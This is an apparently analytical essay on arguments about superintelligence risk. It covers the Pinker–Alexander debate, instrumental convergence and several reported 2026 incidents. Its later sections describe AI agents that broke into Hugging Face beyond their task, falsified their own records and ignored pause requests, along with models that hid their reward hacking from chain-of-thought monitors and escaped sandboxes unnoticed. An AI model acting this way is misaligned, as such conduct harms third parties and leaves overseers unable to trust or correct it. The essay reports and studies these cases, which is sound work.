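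The argument resumed in September 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates reward "zingers and gotchas", and explained why he doubted the catastrophe scenarios. He still called most of them preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maker.

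*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) answered in October that its author didn't need a theory of intelligence. Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will pass humans at some point. He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument that it will do so just before human level.

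He also went back over Pinker's record. At the time of the 2022 discussions, language models couldn't reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker was among those more impressed by its blunders. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker also doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

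Pinker's theory allows machines to improve, since engineers can keep adding gadgets. The better evidence against it is that so many abilities have improved together. Alexander notes that the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and there is evidence of similar patterns in other primates and in rats. The cause may be different in machines, because a newer model usually has more data and computing power, which improve all of its skills. But a machine that is better at everything is a cause for concern whether it has one general ability or many separate gadgets.

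Pinker also says that any intelligent system depends on knowledge that it can get only by observation and experiment, and the comparison between GPT models doesn't refute this. A brilliant chemist can't find out by thought alone whether a new drug will damage the liver. The need for experiments could make a superintelligence's progress slower and its plans less reliable than the word suggests, but it doesn't make superintelligence impossible.

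### How soon, and how fast?

A superintelligent AI could arrive soon but develop gradually, or arrive a century from now and advance dramatically within a week. An early arrival would leave less time to solve alignment beforehand, while rapid development would leave less time to correct mistakes.

Bensinger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They also think AI won't stay near the human level for long. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest Go professionals in a match to never losing a match to the best. But Go has fixed rules and instant results, and a program can play millions of games against itself, while drug research doesn't allow that kind of repetition.

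The fear of a sudden leap depends on recursive self-improvement. Bostrom described a system's intelligence as growing at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Human engineers supply most of the effort at first. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the AI supplies most of it, so the effort increases as the AI gets smarter.

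Suppose that an AI's intelligence, *I*, grows over time, *t*, at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve, and that the effort is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance rises with the square of *I*, the rate is *c*/*I*, and progress keeps slowing down even though smarter and smarter machines are doing the research. Whether self-improvement produces an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out, which nobody can measure properly, partly because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

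Brundage collects three early doubts about this part of the book. The economist Robin Hanson thought that intelligence is made up of many separate skills, with no one place to improve it, and he couldn't see how a single project could outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology leads to faster progress, which is a problem for a formula that relies on effort. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio, who signed Tegmark's call for a ban ten years later, suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity, which could also explain why whales have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent. He added that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses.

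An intelligence explosion also faces physical obstacles. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligence that designs a better chip in an instant but then has to manufacture it. That takes a fabrication plant, rare materials from around the world and a great deal of electricity. This is a serious obstacle if the explosion needs new hardware, but an AI could also find better ways to use existing chips.

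*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares the whole theory with the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no sustained recursive self-improvement, sixty years after Irving Good proposed the idea. It also calls current AI models narrow, a description that was already hard to defend then and is harder to defend now. Since then, AI has taken on a growing share of the work of building better AI, though people still direct it. Even if there had been no self-improvement at all by 2025, that would have been weak evidence against Bostrom, who expected it to begin only when AI became good at AI research.

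Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the speed for a different reason. They call AI a normal technology, but an important one, like electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks are slower still to adopt AI for decisions where a mistake could kill or ruin someone. So even if AI's abilities jumped overnight, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect its effects to spread over decades, leaving time to notice and fix problems.

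They are probably right about much of the economy. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is trained, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. A misaligned AI that escaped human control wouldn't need customers either. Slow adoption therefore protects better against AI's ordinary side effects than against the disaster in Bostrom's book.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that if AI develops gradually, developers can make it safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and correcting the faults. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that humanity gets only one try, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone has to be safe the first time. Barnett and his co-founders see no reason to expect a sharp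 line between AI that is too weak to do this and AI that is strong enough. They argue that AI systems will pass through a middle stage similar to Microsoft's position today, since nobody could easily switch the company off but it cannot take over the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if people tried to enslave young dragons, it wouldn't matter much how slowly the dragons grew up, because the adults would roast their captors. Barnett and his co-founders reasonably object that nobody can learn much from the growth of imaginary animals. If a weak AI's behaviour reliably predicts what a stronger version would do, gradual progress will give people many chances to correct their mistakes. But if weak systems behave well only because they couldn't get away with anything else, a dangerous fault may stay hidden until the systems are stronger. Even when a fault shows up, somebody has to be willing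 to stop and fix it.

### Would its goals be ours?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage gives the example of someone as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would seem very strange to us, but the description isn't contradictory. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For instance, a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal couldn't pursue it.

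Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think moral truths exist and a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might be kinder than we are. But it could know what is right without caring, as some intelligent criminals seem to. Defenders of this objection need to show that moral knowledge would motivate every possible mind, even one unlike ours.

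Pinker, often described as Bostrom's opponent, defends something close to the orthogonality thesis. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, and he thinks an AI could be like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, who cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. Bostrom would agree that such an AI is possible, but it would be difficult to build. If intelligence brings neither good nor bad goals with it, the builders have to supply good ones. Pinker's argument that an intelligent machine would understand our intentions doesn't solve this problem, because by his own reasoning the machine could understand them without sharing them.

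Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will produce AI with alien preferences. They compare it to evolution, which selected for genes that spread and ended up with people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues consider this a poor comparison because evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection in the network a little at a time to improve its score. This is more like how a brain learns. People who grow up in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in their case, training produces the intended preferences.

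Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by AI as evidence, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants. Barnett and his co-founders reply that all of it is distinctly human. This is a good reply to the claim that AI has alien drives, but Bostrom's premise is only that an AI's goals may differ from ours. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that any single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, probably because of ordinary selfishness.

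Even when training closely shapes an AI's behaviour, it can still go wrong, because developers can reward only what they can measure. If the people who grade an AI's answers prefer confident ones, they may train it to sound confident when it is wrong. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review written in Rand's voice, Alexander's side of the argument with Pinker about goals rests on this kind of failure, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training or finds a shortcut to the reward. Robbins' Rand replies that a machine "wants nothing", but a program that has learned a shortcut will keep taking it whether or not people call that wanting.

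A superintelligence could plausibly acquire bad goals. Judging how likely this is requires experiments with real systems, some of which have already lied or cheated in tests.

### Would it seek power?

Bostrom argued that AIs with very different final goals would find several of the same intermediate steps useful, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. The most obvious step is staying in operation. An AI would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, just as a loving father would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to his children. Becoming smarter, inventing better technology and acquiring more resources would help with almost any goal.

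Pinker thinks that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human psychology onto them. In humans, intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals because both evolved through competition. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he describes that desire as a brain circuit in one kind of primate, not part of the nature of intelligence. He says an AI that people design need not have it.

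Intelligence doesn't bring an urge to dominate, but instrumental convergence doesn't rely on one. Russell gives the example of a robot that cares only about fetching the coffee. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so if the robot can foresee that someone will switch it off, it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody has built in a fear of death.

That reason is stronger for some jobs than for others. A coffee robot would gain very little by seizing a power station, and trying to would probably delay the coffee. An AI with a goal that takes many years, or that it can never finish, has much more use for extra resources. Ceglowski doubted that even a very clever machine would have such single-minded ambition. He described a brilliant roommate who had no interest in taking over the world and mostly lay around. But an AI company is unlikely to sell a product like the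 roommate, because customers pay for systems that keep working on a long task until it is finished.

Russell also thinks that developers could avoid the problem by building machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot has a plan with a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it explains the plan and lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. A robot whose only goal is to serve her interests will therefore let her switch it off.

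This result, which Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley call the off-switch game, shows that some goals give an AI a reason to *allow* shutdown. That is why the premise has to be about most goals rather than all. But the calculation assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one and that the robot already cares about her interests, and getting it to care is a large part of the alignment problem. Also, if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by asking her.

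### Could it win?

An AI could have the wrong goals and seek power and still lose. Ceglowski gave two examples in which a great advantage in intelligence wasn't enough. Hawking couldn't have got an unwilling cat into its carrier, however brilliant he was and however carefully he studied the behaviour of cats. And in 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to subdue emus.

Hawking had people who could have caught the cat for him, though, and intelligence is very useful for getting other people to act. Most dictators couldn't win a fight with their own bodyguards, but the bodyguards still obey them. The history of emus also gives reason for concern. In the nineteenth century, hunters and settlers wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island without an army.

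Pinker similarly objects that an AI without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its chips, supply its electricity and give it robots. In the film *2001*, Dave disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. Pinker admits that one can always imagine a malevolent computer that controls everything and that nobody can switch off, but he says the solution is simple: "Don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares also advise against building one, but they want governments to enforce this.

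Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens his November reply to Alexander with a scenario in which humans do help. It comes from "AI 2027", a forecast with two possible endings that Alexander co-wrote and published in April 2025. In the bad ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It brings cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a soaring stock market, and for a few months it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

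In the story, the AI attacks only once it can run the factories itself, which answers the objection that it would be helpless without people. The story doesn't show that such an attack is likely. A forecast with so many details is less probable than the general outcome it illustrates, because each detail could turn out differently. Pinker could find plenty to ridicule in the scenario, but a reader could reject the drones and the icecaps and still worry about people putting a machine in charge of too much.

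According to Robbins, Pinker thinks AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity protects us against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand power to AI. They disagree mainly about what people will do. Companies already have good commercial reasons to let AI write code and run parts of their business with less supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies also have good reasons to keep control, because mistakes are expensive. They recommend methods engineers already use with other unreliable systems, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it and having a way to cut it off. These limits would work against an AI that is only somewhat smarter than its supervisors, but they are less certain to work against one that can find security flaws its supervisors don't know about or persuade a tired employee to give it more access.

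Pinker trusts norms and institutions more than technical barriers. He points out that rich democracies could put a government camera in every bar and bedroom but haven't, because their citizens wouldn't accept it. This example is less reassuring about an AI that has escaped its owners' control than about an elected government, because voters can't remove the AI.

Pinker and Alexander both expect AI to keep improving, and both think there is some limit to how far it can go. According to Robbins, both also consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. But Robbins reports that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails. Pinker's open letter ran under the statement that the dangers of AI are real, but that "doomerism" may do more harm than good. The two disagree mainly about how far AI could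 surpass people, and whether people would notice and stop a dangerous AI in time.

### Multiplying the premises

Pinker also objects to the length of the argument. In a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that such reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals".

Some hypothetical numbers illustrate his point. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true. Each looks fairly safe, but if they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If she lowers her estimate that an AI could overcome human resistance to 20 percent and leaves the others unchanged, the result falls to about 8 percent. Halving any one of the numbers halves the answer, so a critic needs to find only one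 weak premise.

In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI that seeks power will cause a catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true: 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Multiplied together, these give about 5 percent. He soon raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, so even a careful estimate of this kind can change a lot.

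Carlsmith's condition about the earlier steps matters because the premises are not independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence has the wrong goals and a 50 percent chance that it could defeat us. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 25 percent. But both may depend on how fast AI arrives. Suppose fast and slow arrival are equally likely, and each danger has a 90 percent chance if arrival is fast and a 10 percent chance if it is slow. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of both together is half of 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1, which is 41 percent. Treating them as independent would miss more than a third of the risk.

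The same error can also overstate the risk. If early systems with bad goals cause public accidents, governments may restrict AI, which would make it harder for a later system to defeat humanity. If there is a 50 percent chance that an AI has the wrong goals, but only a 20 percent chance that such an AI would defeat people who have had this warning, the risk is 10 percent rather than 25.

The number of steps also affects the answer. A critic can get a tiny probability of disaster by dividing one premise into four and giving each part a modest probability, particularly if he forgets that the later parts become more likely once the earlier ones are true. Someone who believes in the danger can get a much higher probability by listing ways in which humanity might be saved. Suppose there are four: progress stalls, governments stop it, alignment works, or people catch a misbehaving AI in time. If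 each has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. None of the four numbers looks alarming on its own, but they are no better founded than the critic's.

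## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but evidence can inform some of the numbers in such calculations. Researchers can already study whether AI speeds up AI research and whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended. In 2026 they also had real accidents to study.

### What AI agents can do

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites, and keeps working until it finishes a task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can reliably complete, measured by how long a person would take. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. In March 2024, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes. At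 the current pace, eight doublings take less than three years and turn four minutes into 17 hours, or about two working days.

In mathematics, AI has moved on from competition problems to open questions such as Navier–Stokes. It has also become good at breaking into computers. In a test called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had between them produced a correct answer at least once on all but 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

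### Is AI improving itself?

In an internal experiment, Anthropic researchers took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, The Next Web reports. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

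If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed in this way, AI would have to take over half the work. This fits Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

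Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

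Both companies can be right, because Anthropic estimated who leads the work, while Google looked at how quickly results arrive, and faster coding doesn't help much if researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish. A remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, is harder to reconcile with these findings. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Perhaps AI had begun to contribute more in the six weeks since the report, or perhaps he was using the term for any help that AI gives. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and neither company has reported the runaway growth that Bostrom described.

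*Humanity in the Age of AI* argued in 2025 that the returns on AI research were falling. Annual spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a popular multiple-choice exam for language models had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the gains had to shrink as scores approached 100 percent. The paper's better point was that humans had come up with every major new design of the period. Anthropic's estimate suggests that the division of labour has since begun to change, though it doesn't show who had the important ideas.

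### Cheating, and hiding it

Some AI models learn to collect their reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In an old example that OpenAI cites, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Today's models do it too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

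Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought, which people can read to catch cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly affected the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's safety report about a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

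In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably what stopped it from mentioning them in the other run. This doesn't require the model to have decided to deceive anyone, because training strengthened whatever scored well, and silent cheating scored better than open cheating. The result is a problem for people who expect developers to make AI safe by correcting each fault as it appears, because here the correction stopped the model from mentioning its shortcuts but not from taking them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon itself didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

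### Are people still able to monitor AI?

Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI warned on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this is getting more difficult. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

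One of those properties is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. When AISI told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

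AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

That figure leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of the total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. So the test measured what the model can do when told to, and the refusals suggest that it was much less inclined to escape than able to.

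Models have also become good at noticing tests. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It isn't yet the treacherous turn Bostrom worried about, because a model can recognize a test and behave no differently.

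The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) suggests that monitoring will get harder still. Models that are better at predicting text also tend to reason better without writing it down, and training by reward can give them more control over what they write. The study describes its measures as imperfect, but predicts that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that takes a lot of reasoning.

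### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the ExploitGym test on tens of thousands of agents and had meant to keep them offline and isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

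The incident began with agents that had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents soon found another way to produce the flags, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the days the agents spent hacking another company didn't improve their scores.

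Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," but carried on. Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated that as permission. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

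Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 20 percent of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent succeeded in falsifying small parts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a falsified record would mislead people too.

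Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and couldn't question the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent. They warn that it often sided with the agents it was reading about, and that they can't rule out that it lied to them. Their counts are probably more reliable than their description of what the agents were thinking.

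The attack was not an isolated case. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during testing. AISI also had an incident in its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results.

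### The sceptics' reading

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, discussed the public alarm in an October interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He said it was "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He sees agents differently, and worries about cybersecurity and product liability. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face was a serious product failure, and the maker should be responsible for it, as a car company is for bad brakes.

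Other sceptics object to how people describe the incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the important issues. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Hiltzik (2026) would rather people worried about the humans behind the bots.

Sceptics can reasonably call the test contrived, since OpenAI assigned its agents to hack, reduced their safeguards and gave many of them an impossible task. Sceptics can also argue that the agents were following prompts. Other agents had sent them assignments, which they may have taken for instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings.

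OpenAI largely concedes that its engineering was poor. It hadn't switched on the monitors it used elsewhere, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that was. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

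Kaplan's objection works against the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and resents us, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that idea. The agents in July only had to want a passing score, in the sense that they kept working towards it. The complaint about contrived tests applies better to AISI's sandboxes, where researchers told the models to escape, than to the attack on Hugging Face, a real company that no human had told the agents to attack. The agents weren't simply following their prompt either, because it ruled out the shortcuts they were looking for. The target they were given helps to explain the attack, but it wasn't an instruction to carry one out.

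Poor engineering explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. OpenAI found that more complicated kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had then reinforced them. Poor engineering also weakens the case against the warnings, because Pinker relies on people to test an AI before giving it power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect its owners to redesign it when it misbehaves. OpenAI eventually paused some training and tightened its security, but it did not connect the break-in with its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July.

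### From cheating to takeover

By the end of 2026, it is hard to deny that training can give AI systems goals their developers didn't intend, or that these systems sometimes conceal what they do. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the July attack "exactly what has been predicted". He is clearly right in one respect, because the agents collected passwords and administrator rights that were useful for passing a test, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

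The agents also evidently cared less about staying in operation than about their common project, which isn't what the theory might lead one to expect. Many ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, and some crashed or ended their own runs, to learn something that would help the others cheat. This isn't entirely comforting, since agents that make sacrifices for one another could be harder to stop than selfish ones. But they didn't always work well together. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and at least one tried to stop the others from taking private data.

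None of this makes a takeover likely. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. Activity fell sharply when many of the runs ended, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a plan beyond beating the test. To take over, an AI would have to pursue a dangerous goal for far longer, stay hidden from people looking for it and defeat them once they found it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but denies that human extinction by 2030 follows.

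How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what he expected. Suppose he put the chance of an eventual takeover at 5 percent. Suppose he also thought incidents like July's were 90 percent likely if a takeover was coming and 60 percent likely if it wasn't, since a system that earns rewards by cheating will cheat in either case. The incidents should then raise his estimate only to about 7 percent (0.045 divided by the sum of 0.045 and 0.57). If he thought they were only 10 percent likely if no takeover was coming, his estimate should rise to about 32 percent.

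*Humanity in the Age of AI* argued in November 2025 that the continued absence of strategic misalignment called for a "Bayesian update toward skepticism". By the same reasoning, people should become less sceptical now that agents have coordinated an attack and tampered with their own records. The sceptics who were most confident that nothing like this would happen have the most reason to reconsider.

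## Do AI researchers share the concern?

Worry about extinction was already common among AI researchers before the attack on Hugging Face. In a 2023 survey, the typical researcher saw about a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Most also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and when another team asked researchers what worried them most, very few named an existential risk. Most surveys took place before July 2026, so they can't show whether the attack changed many sceptics' minds.

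### The early polls

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied partly on a poll he had helped to run when he discussed when human-level AI might arrive. He and Müller sent a short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31 percent) answered.

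The median survey respondent gave 2040 as the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Asked to divide 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity, respondents gave an average of 18 percent to the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

That average depends heavily on who answered. The AGI conference-goers put the chance of the worst outcome at 24 percent, while the most cited authors put it at 8 percent. Only 29 of those authors replied, however. About two thirds of the answers came from the conference-goers, who had chosen to spend several days on the subject.

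Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, criticized the sample in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 and published a poll of his own. He asked the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty (41 percent) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent thought it would never happen. According to the article's headline, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

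But Etzioni had asked researchers only when they expected superintelligence, as Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell pointed out in the same magazine a few weeks later. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he had been warning about the danger since at least 2014. Anyone who expected superintelligence in 2060 and thought it would probably kill everybody would have given the same answer. The poll was good evidence that leading researchers didn't expect superintelligence soon, but it didn't show whether they feared it.

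### The 2023 survey

The most cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part, about 15 percent.

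A survey asked AI researchers how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and permanent way. The 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Depending on the version, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

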